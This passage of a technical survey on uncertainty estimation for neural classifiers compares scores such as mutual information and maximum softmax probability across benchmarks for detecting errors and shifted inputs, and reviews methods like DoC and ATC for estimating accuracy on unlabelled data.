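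Expected entropy also depends on how much the model has learned. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty inherent in an image, should not change with more training data, but expected entropy fell in three of four experiments. Mutual information was low even for the smallest training sets, where the classifiers performed poorly. De Jong and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 and found that expected entropy rose with more data, probably because they trained for more epochs (passes through the training set) when the set was small, and long training pushes outputs towards certainty.

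### Alternative measures

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, attribute the problem to the averaged output. Mutual information compares each member with the average as if the average were the truth, but there may be no plausible network that produces it. They instead average the KL divergences over all pairs of members. The result is never smaller than mutual information and has no upper limit. It is 2.25 nats instead of 0.637 for the two members that contradict each other in the table above, but it is still zero when the members share an error.

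They tested how well the measure separates ordinary ImageNet images from ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images. With Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.682 and the pairwise measure had 0.720. With an ensemble of different pretrained networks, the two were practically equal, at 0.717 and 0.718. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, the pairwise measure did better with dropout (0.860 against 0.829) and slightly worse with the ensemble (0.880 against 0.890).

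Sale and colleagues proposed variance in place of entropy. Each class becomes a separate yes-or-no outcome, and the total uncertainty splits as follows, where the averages and the variance run over the members:

Σₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) = Σₖ average of pₘₖ(1 − pₘₖ) + Σₖ variance of pₘₖ

For the contradictory members, this gives 0.50 = 0.02 + 0.48. The last term depends only on how far apart the outputs are, which removes the objection about their location. *An Isotropic Approach* also states that the measure avoids all the violations it lists, including the one about complete ignorance. That can't be right for ignorance in the sense of Wimmer and colleagues, because a probability spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, less than the 1/4 for two opposed certainties.

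Variance and mutual information are close relatives. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) expands the entropy around the averaged output to second order. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

I ≈ ½ Σₖ (variance of pₘₖ) / p̄ₖ

Mutual information thus gives extra weight to disagreement about classes with a low average probability. In practice, the choice between mutual information and a variance-based measure may matter little. In tests on genomic data, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) found that mutual information and the standard deviation across predictions ranked the inputs almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98. (A rank correlation is 1 if two scores order the inputs identically and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.) *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier,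 2026) compared variance-based and entropy-based measures on 99 small datasets, using classifiers that judge whether two inputs belong to the same class. The variance-based measures matched or beat the entropy-based ones.

A more radical approach is to stop averaging the predictions. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, describe measures for credal sets, sets of probability distributions that all count as possible. One measure takes the highest entropy in the set as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. If every distribution is possible, the epistemic part is at its maximum, as Wimmer and colleagues require. But the measure is sensitive to outliers. Suppose nine members of an ensemble output (0.99, 0.01) and one outputs (0.01, 0.99), and the set also includes all mixtures of these outputs.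 The epistemic part is 0.637, the same as if the members were split evenly, whereas mutual information falls to 0.286.

None of these proposals has replaced mutual information. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but uses it because it is widespread, has a strong conceptual basis and has worked in practice.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested how well the two parts separate in practice. They reimplemented nineteen methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, temperature scaling and a plain network, and evaluated them on thirteen tasks using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, every method started from the same pretrained 50-layer network and trained for another 50 epochs. The ImageNet results cover only eighteen methods because one had memory and stability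 problems. For each method, they tried up to fourteen scores and used the one that worked best.

Twelve of the methods produce a range of outputs for each input, from which one can compute both expected entropy and mutual information. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Images with high expected entropy nearly always had high mutual information too, so computing both added little information beyond a single score.

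Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the model has had less chance to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part to be at most 0.45 by comparing the disagreement among human annotators with an epistemic score from a different decomposition. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a score from a plain network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training examples.

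The results on predicting correctness matter more for detecting a model's errors. Most methods detected errors with an AUROC within 0.014 of the plain network's. Newer methods were no better than deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, and neither of these improved much on a single network. Two evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, did considerably better, but they classified less accurately, and their advantage disappeared when methods were compared at similar accuracy.

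The differences were larger on other tasks:

- **Detecting shifted images.** The Mahalanobis score was best at telling mildly corrupted images from clean ones. It was also the only method trained on examples of that kind of corruption, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger. The scores based on disagreement were often not the best that a method could produce.
- **Estimating ambiguity.** For almost all methods, the rank correlation between the uncertainty score and the disagreement among human annotators was between 0.37 and 0.46.
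- **Calibration.** Temperature scaling did no better than the plain network at ranking errors, but it had a much lower ECE.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested the scores on increasingly corrupted images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest corruption level, while the scores' AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and AUROC fell together. They suspect ImageNet's wide variety of images explains the difference, and they warn against drawing conclusions from CIFAR-10 alone. The methods' rankings on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less on nine of the thirteen tasks.

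Later work supports the finding about correctness. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods on ImageNet by their accuracy on the predictions left after rejecting the most uncertain ones. A single network was highly competitive, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting images from unrelated datasets. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports a similar pattern among the scores of one ensemble. MSP was better than mutual information for rejecting likely errors but worse for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

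The worked cases show why mutual information does poorly at finding errors. When both members output (0.5, 0.5), mutual information is zero, yet the prediction is wrong half the time if those probabilities are correct. Errors on ambiguous inputs lower accuracy as much as errors on unfamiliar ones, and MSP and predictive entropy respond to both kinds of input.

Even for unfamiliar inputs, mutual information works only if the ensemble members are different enough. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested an ensemble whose members differed only in their last layer. On ImageNet-O, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.561, below the 0.600 of predictive entropy. With an ensemble of entirely different networks, mutual information had the higher AUROC, at 0.717 against 0.703.

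### Does correlation prove that the separation fails?

De Jong and colleagues dispute the conclusion that Mucsányi and colleagues draw from the high correlations. If the images that are hard to see are also the ones the model's training data covers least, then even perfect estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty would be correlated. They argue that a better test is to change one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed. Only the estimate of the kind that changed should change.

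In two experiments, they measured how closely the average of each estimate followed the model's error rate. In the first, they trained models on growing shares of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the second, they replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. The table gives the absolute correlations for a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet.

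| Estimate | Training set size varied | Labels randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.974 (ideal: 1) | 0.015 (ideal: 0) |
| Pairwise KL divergence | 0.973 (ideal: 1) | 0.687 (ideal: 0) |
| Expected entropy | 0.947 (ideal: 0) | 0.999 (ideal: 1) |

Mutual information passed both tests. Expected entropy failed one because it tracked the size of the training set almost as closely as the label noise. The pairwise measure of Schweighofer and colleagues, meant as an improvement, did respond to label noise. On four smaller datasets, no method fully separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

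Pretraining made the separation worse. When De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10, mutual information was very small and the two estimates were almost completely mixed up. They suggest that pretraining may have affected the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues, who started from a pretrained network. It can't be the whole explanation, because Mucsányi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and found even higher correlations.

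The two studies also measure different things. De Jong and colleagues average scores over a whole test set, and they concede that success there does not guarantee success on individual inputs, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues compare scores image by image. Average mutual information could change correctly with the size of the training set even if mutual information ranked the images within one test set in nearly the same order as expected entropy. A system that must choose between asking a person and taking another picture needs the separation to work for each image.

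In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) obtained reference values for individual images from datasets in which many people labelled each image. The spread of the human labels serves as the true aleatoric uncertainty. The true epistemic uncertainty is the model's excess loss over a perfect predictor, whose output matches the distribution of human labels. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, the two reference values had a correlation of 0.87. Even perfect estimates would therefore be highly correlated there, which supports de Jong and colleagues. It also makes a correlation of 0.93 between the estimated parts on CIFAR-10 much weaker evidence of failure than it seemed.

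Current methods may not separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty well. In two of the datasets that Paplhám and colleagues used, the true values of the two clearly differ, so good separate estimates would be valuable. They measured how far each method's decisions about which inputs to reject fell short of the best possible ones, on a scale from 0 (optimal) to 1 (random). Using the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates instead of its best single estimate reduced this shortfall by only 4% on one dataset and 9% on the other, leaving shortfalls of 0.40 and 0.28. *An Isotropic Approach* also cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random once the data contain substantial aleatoric uncertainty.

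Part of the problem is that a finite ensemble can produce only certain combinations of expected entropy and mutual information. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works out which ones. With two classes and an averaged output of (0.99, 0.01), predictive entropy is 0.056, and mutual information is largest when all but one member output (1, 0). In an ensemble of five, the remaining member would output (0.95, 0.05), so expected entropy would be 0.040 and mutual information at most 0.016. With two members the maximum is 0.007. Mutual information could reach the full 0.056 only with a hundred members, one of which is certain of the other class.

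When a small ensemble is very confident, most of its predictive entropy has to count as aleatoric, whatever the actual source of the uncertainty. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so this limit affects them more. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, accuracy improved, but mutual information fell to about 20% of predictive entropy. Adding ensemble members raised that share again. A threshold on mutual information that works for one ensemble may therefore fail after the developer moves to a larger network or changes the number of members.

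## How well the scores pick out individual errors

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) takes no extra computation, so another score is worth using for error detection only if it beats MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made this comparison standard in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained image and text classifiers and measured how well MSP separated correct from incorrect test predictions.

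| Task | Error rate | AUROC for errors | Mean MSP on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |
| Parts of speech in newswire text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 71% |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 80%, which taken at face value implies that four in five of them were right. But correct predictions usually had even higher confidence, so ranking predictions by confidence helped identify the errors.

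An AUROC of 0.93 still means many false alarms when errors are rare. If the scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the errors also flags about 11% of the correct predictions. Among 10,000 predictions with 500 errors, it would flag 400 errors and about 1,000 correct predictions, so fewer than three in ten flagged predictions would be errors.

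Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MSP to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It worked well when the two looked very different, with an AUROC of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 images against photographs of scenes. It did worse when they were similar. For a classifier trained on posts from 15 newsgroups, the AUROC for separating those posts from posts in five other newsgroups was only 0.75. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire text, the AUROC for telling weblog text from newswire was 0.61, and the tagger's mean confidence on the weblog words was 93%. But the tagger may have been right about most of those words, since weblogs use the same parts of speech, so MSP's poor performance at recognising weblogs doesn't show that it misses the tagger's errors.

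### The FD-Shifts benchmark

By 2022, researchers in four lines of work were proposing confidence scores, each with its own tests. Jaeger and colleagues brought the four lines together in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. It uses six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife-camera photographs, tissue slides, and BREEDS, which groups ImageNet photographs into broad classes. The shifts between training and test data include corruptions, new classes and new sub-classes. A new sub-class might be a species of ape missing from the training data, for which "ape" is still the right answer.

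ConfidNet's results illustrate the reason for ranking the scores by AURC. ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a higher AUROC than MSP averaged over Monte Carlo dropout passes. But the dropout classifier made fewer errors and had a lower (better) AURC on both datasets (67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100, multiplied by 1,000).

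The table gives AURC values, also multiplied by 1,000, for convolutional networks. The dropout scores use 50 passes.

| Score | BREEDS, familiar | BREEDS, new sub-classes | CIFAR-100, familiar | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.19 | 175 | 70.2 | 289 |
| Softmax entropy | 8.21 | 174 | 77.0 | 308 |
| MSP with dropout | 7.79 | 173 | 67.0 | 269 |
| Predictive entropy with dropout | 7.89 | 173 | 72.4 | 273 |
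| Mutual information with dropout | 8.19 | 176 | 76.9 | 282 |

On BREEDS, the choice of score hardly matters, but the shift makes every AURC more than twenty times as large. For plain MSP, the average error rate among retained predictions rises from 0.8% to 17.5%. At least some of the increase comes from the classifier making more errors under shift, rather than from worse ranking. A classifier that is wrong 40% of the time has an AURC of 94 (times 1,000) even with a perfect ranking.

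None of the published alternatives beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of failures. MSP, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on all the familiar test sets and under every kind of shift except new classes. Some alternatives did better on particular test sets. DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier to abstain on uncertain inputs, had an AURC (lower is better) of 4.08 on familiar tissue slides, against 6.93 for MSP with dropout. But it did worse than MSP with dropout on shifted slides (218 against 151) and on familiar wildlife photographs (101 against 52.6).

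Dropout doesn't reliably help either. When Jaeger and colleagues used a vision transformer on the shifted tissue slides, MSP had an AURC (lower is better) of 62.5 without dropout and 304 with it.

The benchmark results also did not support the usual interpretation of mutual information as a measure of missing knowledge. Under that interpretation, mutual information should do better than expected entropy under shift and worse on familiar data. It generally did worse on familiar data, but it did not do better under shift. This fits the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found between the two scores.

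Small differences in AURC deserve some caution because a few very confident errors can change it a lot. Suppose a model makes one error in 100 predictions. If that error is the most confident prediction, the AURC is 0.052, and if it ranks 50th, the AURC is 0.007. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction that divides the number of retained errors by the number of all predictions instead of the number of retained predictions. The same two cases then give 0.010 and 0.005.

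With this measure, the three best scores changed on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, predictive entropy with dropout had a better AURC than the DeepGamblers score, although DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC. Traub and colleagues attribute this to a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A difference such as 7.79 against 7.89 is therefore weak evidence that one score is better, but mislabelled images can't explain a rise from 8 to 175.

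### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

Scores other than MSP were clearly useful only when the shift introduced new classes. Jaeger and colleagues left errors on familiar images out of these tests, so a score only had to separate correct predictions on familiar images from unfamiliar images. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with unfamiliar images from TinyImageNet, the largest logit did better than MSP, with an AURC of 270 against 321. For a transformer trained on house numbers and tested with unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10, the distance-based Mahalanobis score had an AURC of 48.8, against 52.7 for MSP.

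The same scores did worse at finding ordinary errors. On familiar BREEDS images, the transformer's AURC was 1.89 with MSP, 3.49 with the largest logit and 4.71 with the Mahalanobis score.

The largest logit can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but bad at detecting errors. For example, an image of a cat next to a dog might have logits (8, 8, 0), with strong evidence for both classes, while a cactus that weakly resembles a cat might have logits (3, 0, 0). MSP is 0.50 for the first image and 0.91 for the second, while the largest logit is 8 for the first and 3 for the second. The largest logit correctly ranks the cactus as less familiar, but it also gives high confidence to the prediction for the first image, which is little better than a coin toss. The overall size of the logits helps to detect unfamiliar inputs, while the differences between them, which are all that softmax keeps, help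 to detect errors.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither logits nor features can reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. Uncertainty about which known class is right differs from uncertainty about whether any of them is. The first kind is high for an ambiguous familiar image but may be very low for an unfamiliar one.

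Scores based on features have a different problem, because a classifier learns only features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. In tests with ImageNet classifiers, they improved the score's performance by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space. However, they needed examples of the unfamiliar data to choose those directions, and the best choice for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

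Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors and flag some correct outputs. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested models that outline organs and tumours in scans. The models did well on some scans from shifted data and failed on some from the same source as the training data. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is the same as detecting errors only when the inputs come from new classes, which a classifier always gets wrong.

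### Confidence that rounds to one

Some comparisons may have underrated MSP because of rounding. Computers usually store softmax outputs as 32-bit numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about 0.99999994. With two classes, MSP therefore rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. Predictions with gaps of 20 and 30 then get the same confidence, although the second should rank higher. The limit is about 8 for 16-bit numbers and 37 for 64-bit numbers. *ADS-C* reports a median gap of 14.4 for CIFAR-10, which is not far below the 32-bit limit.

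Jaeger and colleagues discovered the fault when they stored logits with 16 bits to save disk space and saw the ranking deteriorate. They then found that the standard 32 bits were not enough either. These are their results for MSP with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10:

| Precision | Outputs affected by rounding | AUROC for errors | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.30% | 7.61 |
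| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.85% | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.90% | 0.95 |

The transformer's accuracy was 98.76% at every precision, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On BREEDS, moving from 32 to 64 bits raised the transformer's AUROC from 88.88% to 94.35%. The problem hardly affected the convolutional networks, which were less confident. On CIFAR-10, their AUROC was 93.73% at both precisions.

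Converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first, fixes this rounding problem. Converting the probabilities afterwards doesn't help, because predictions whose top probability rounded to 1 are already tied. Softmax entropy is less vulnerable because computers store numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near one. The tiny probabilities of the other classes still contribute to the entropy when the top probability has rounded to 1. If a new score beats MSP on a very confident transformer, rounding may partly explain the lead if the researchers computed MSP from 32-bit logits.

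### Medical images

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. They evaluated the scores with AUROC, whereas FD-Shifts used AURC. They trained nearly all the classifiers with the same amount of dropout so that differences in training would not distort the comparison.

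No score consistently beat softmax confidence, even though the comparisons used different measures, which suggests that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Tests with two other network architectures gave the same result. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not consistently improve the ranking of the remaining errors. TrustScore compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It did well on some datasets but badly on kidney cells and pneumonia X-rays, where the classes were not well separated in feature space.

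The AUROC exceeded 0.75 on every dataset, which is clearly better than chance but leaves many errors undetected. If the scores for correct and incorrect predictions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 means that a threshold that flags 20% of the correct predictions still misses about 45% of the errors. Bernhardt and colleagues measured the share of errors missed at this false-alarm rate and found it very high on most of the datasets.

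These tests were not designed to cover shifted data. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) added image corruptions, data from other clinics and unseen variants of diseases. The table gives AURC as a percentage.

| Score | Chest X-rays, familiar | Chest X-rays, other sources | Skin lesions, familiar | Skin lesions, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
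| MSP | 15.3 | 23.1 | 0.544 | 49.3 |
| Softmax entropy | 15.5 | 23.6 | 0.544 | 49.3 |
| MSP with dropout | 14.9 | 22.1 | 0.544 | 49.3 |
| Predictive entropy with dropout | 15.1 | 22.7 | 0.544 | 49.3 |

MSP and entropy tie on skin lesions because there are only two classes, benign and malignant. MSP with dropout was the best method overall. But on types of lesion missing from the training data, about half of the retained predictions were wrong on average, whichever of these scores was used to select them. DeVries and Taylor's score did somewhat better there, with an AURC of 45.5. It also beat all the others on skin images from one clinic but did poorly on images from another. Bungert and colleagues concluded that these systems were generally not reliable enough for clinical use.

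### Tests from 2026

Recent comparisons still find no other standard score that reliably beats MSP, although adding a second source of information can bring small gains. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested four convolutional networks on four image datasets. The average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.876 for MSP, 0.870 for softmax entropy, 0.804 for the largest logit and 0.784 for the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits).

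Researchers mainly wanted to know whether a prediction is more likely to be right if it stays the same when the image is changed slightly. They altered each image in six ways, such as rotating or blurring it slightly, and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. The resulting consistency score had an AUROC of only 0.819 and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as maximum softmax probability (MSP).

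Kalita and Singh explain this result by noting that the predicted class changes only if the alteration moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the top two classes. Among predictions with similar gaps, the distance the logits moved separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of just 0.515. Whether the class changes therefore depends mostly on the gap, which MSP already reflects.

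Averaging the softmax outputs over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image, a related method, did beat MSP, raising the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on 14 networks trained for CIFAR-10. This method improves the probabilities instead of measuring whether they agree. An ensemble of five output layers on a shared network barely helped, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.851 for a single output layer.

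Consistency was more useful on noisy images, where the networks were very overconfident. Its AUROC there was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit gap's. But when Kalita and Singh combined consistency with confidence and fitted the combination on clean images, the AUROC on noisy images rose by only 0.009. A larger gain required labelled examples of similar noise, which are not available when labels are missing.

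*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares 19 existing scores on corrupted, redrawn and unusually hard versions of ImageNet, using five networks. The table gives the average AUROC for errors on three of them.

| Score | Vision Transformer | ConvNeXt | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Largest logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
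| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Shin and Kim's method | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The Mahalanobis score came fairly close to MSP on two networks but was worse than guessing on the Vision Transformer. A score that works on one network can therefore fail on another, and detecting the failure requires labels.

Shin and Kim argue that distances in feature space mostly repeat what MSP already measures, namely how clearly the network separates the classes. Their method removes the directions in which the features vary most, measures how far the input then lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with MSP. It sets the weight of each part using labelled familiar data, so it needs no examples of the shift. In 379 of 385 combinations of network and shift, its AUROC was at least as high as MSP's, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The gains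 were also small, and largest for the networks on which MSP did worst. The method cannot detect an error when the input looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

Another option is to use separate scores for errors and for unfamiliar inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if MSP and an outlier score each pass a threshold, and count every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. For an ImageNet classifier, adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP lowered the AURC (times 1,000) from 98 to 77 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only from 241 to 226 when they were similar. These figures are optimistic because the calculation uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage.

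In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on one kind of unfamiliar image and applied them to another. They used the F1 score, which is high when most accepted predictions are right and the system accepts most of the familiar inputs it classifies correctly. A CIFAR-100 classifier scored 24.4 out of 100 with MSP alone, 24.9 with an outlier score alone and 26.0 with both. Thresholds chosen with the test labels would have given 31.9, so the choice of thresholds mattered more than the second score.

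## Turning confidence scores into an accuracy estimate

The simplest methods for estimating a model's accuracy on a batch need only its confidence scores on that batch and, in most cases, a labelled source set. They use the source set in different ways, so they work under different kinds of change between source and target data.

### Three methods and ten inputs

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gets 80% of its source inputs right. The table shows its confidence on ten source inputs, eight of which it classified correctly, and on ten unlabeled target inputs. Each row lists the scores from highest to lowest.

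| Data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Target | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Average confidence (AC) is the mean of the target scores, 74.0%. It is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the model is calibrated on the target data. There is some reason to doubt that calibration, because the model seems to be overconfident by 5.7 percentage points on the source data, where its mean score is 85.7% and its accuracy is 80%.

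Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for this gap:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

Here that gives 80 − (85.7 − 74.0) = 68.3%. This estimate is correct only if the model is equally overconfident on both datasets, but the model doesn't have to be calibrated on either.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts inputs instead of averaging their scores. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) defines it as follows:

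1. Compute a score for every source input, such as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or the negative of the softmax entropy.
2. Find a threshold such that the share of source inputs scoring above it equals the source accuracy.
3. Report the share of target inputs scoring above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

In the example, eight source inputs must score above the threshold, so it can be anywhere between 0.65 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.75, five target inputs score above it and the estimate is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.69 includes the input that scored 0.70 and raises the estimate to 60%. A threshold just above 0.65 would give 70%. All three thresholds fit the source data perfectly.

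*On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, by Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, picks the threshold from the observed source scores and counts only inputs strictly below it as errors. Here that gives a threshold of 0.80 and an estimate of 40%, but having a rule for choosing among these thresholds doesn't solve the problem. With thousands of source inputs, neighbouring scores are usually so close together that the choice of threshold hardly matters.

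ATC's accuracy estimate is correct on target data if there are as many wrong predictions above the threshold as right predictions below it. The threshold doesn't have to separate right predictions from wrong ones perfectly. It is chosen so that these two numbers are equal on source data.

AC and DoC have no threshold to choose, but ten inputs are too few for them as well. Even if the target scores were perfectly calibrated, the number of correct predictions would have a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3, so anything from five to nine correct would be unremarkable.

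### When DoC improves on AC

A model's gap, g, is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so g is positive for an overconfident model. AC's error on the target data is g(target). DoC subtracts the source gap from AC's estimate, so its error is g(target) − g(source). DoC is therefore more accurate than AC if the two gaps have the same sign and the target gap is more than half as large as the source gap.

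DoC can improve on AC even when the model's over- or underconfidence shrinks under the shift. If overconfidence falls from 10 points to 8, for example, AC is off by 8 points and DoC by only 2. Kivimäki and colleagues are therefore mistaken in stating a stricter condition, that DoC can improve on AC only if the over- or underconfidence gets worse. They are right that DoC does worse than AC when an underconfident model becomes overconfident, because DoC then corrects in the wrong direction.

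Tests by Ovadia and colleagues showed that overconfidence often grows under shift. When it does, DoC removes only the part of the gap between confidence and accuracy that already existed on source data. One remedy is to use labelled examples of other shifts to learn how much accuracy falls when confidence falls by a given amount. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) introduced DoC and tested it with and without this step.

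They used twelve kinds of network trained on ImageNet. They fitted a linear regression on labelled images with synthetic corruptions to predict the drop in accuracy from the drop in average confidence. They then applied it to natural shifts, such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames, and used the labels there only to check the estimates. They also fitted regressions for several other measures of the difference between two datasets. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of the estimates on the natural shifts for some of the methods.

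| Method | Regression fitted on corrupted images | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | No | 23 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between feature distributions) | Yes | 10.0 |
| AC | No | 9.2 |
| Difference of average entropies | Yes | 7.5 |
| DoC | No | 7.2 |
| DoC with regression | Yes | 5.0 |

Guillory and colleagues report a 46% reduction in error, from 9.2 to 5.0, but this requires the regression. Without the regression, DoC reduced AC's error by 22%.

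The entropy version did worse than DoC, even though it also used a regression. DoC ignores how the probability is spread over the classes the model did not choose, and Guillory and colleagues were surprised that discarding this information helped.

A regression fitted on one kind of shift may not work on another. On corruptions left out of the fitting, difference of confidences (DoC) with regression and the Fréchet distance (another distance between feature distributions) both had an error of 3.9 points, against 7.6 for average confidence (AC). But on natural shifts, the Fréchet distance did worse than AC. DoC with regression also did worse than AC on two of the eight corruptions, both types of blur, and on natural shifts for a network trained with heavily altered images.

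All the methods failed on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. AC was off by 47.6 points and DoC with regression by 38.9. Fitting the regression on natural shifts instead of corruptions lowered DoC's error to 29.3 points, which is still too large for the estimate to be very useful.

### ATC on images and text

Garg and colleagues wanted a method that needs no labelled examples of shift. They compared ATC with AC, DoC without regression and two other methods on image and text classifiers. One of the other methods trains two networks on the same data and estimates the error rate from how often they disagree. The table gives some of the results, as MAE in percentage points, after temperature scaling on source data.

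| Test data | AC | DoC | Disagreement | ATC with MSP | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| Satellite photographs | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
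| ENTITY-13, unseen sub-classes | 21.64 | 21.22 | 20.61 | 10.28 | 6.63 |
| NONLIVING-26, unseen sub-classes | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

On ImageNet's natural shifts, an error of 0.80 points is small enough to distinguish an accuracy of 75% from one of 72%, but AC's error of 6.02 points is too large. AC and DoC have similar errors in most rows because temperature scaling removes most of the source gap that DoC is meant to correct.

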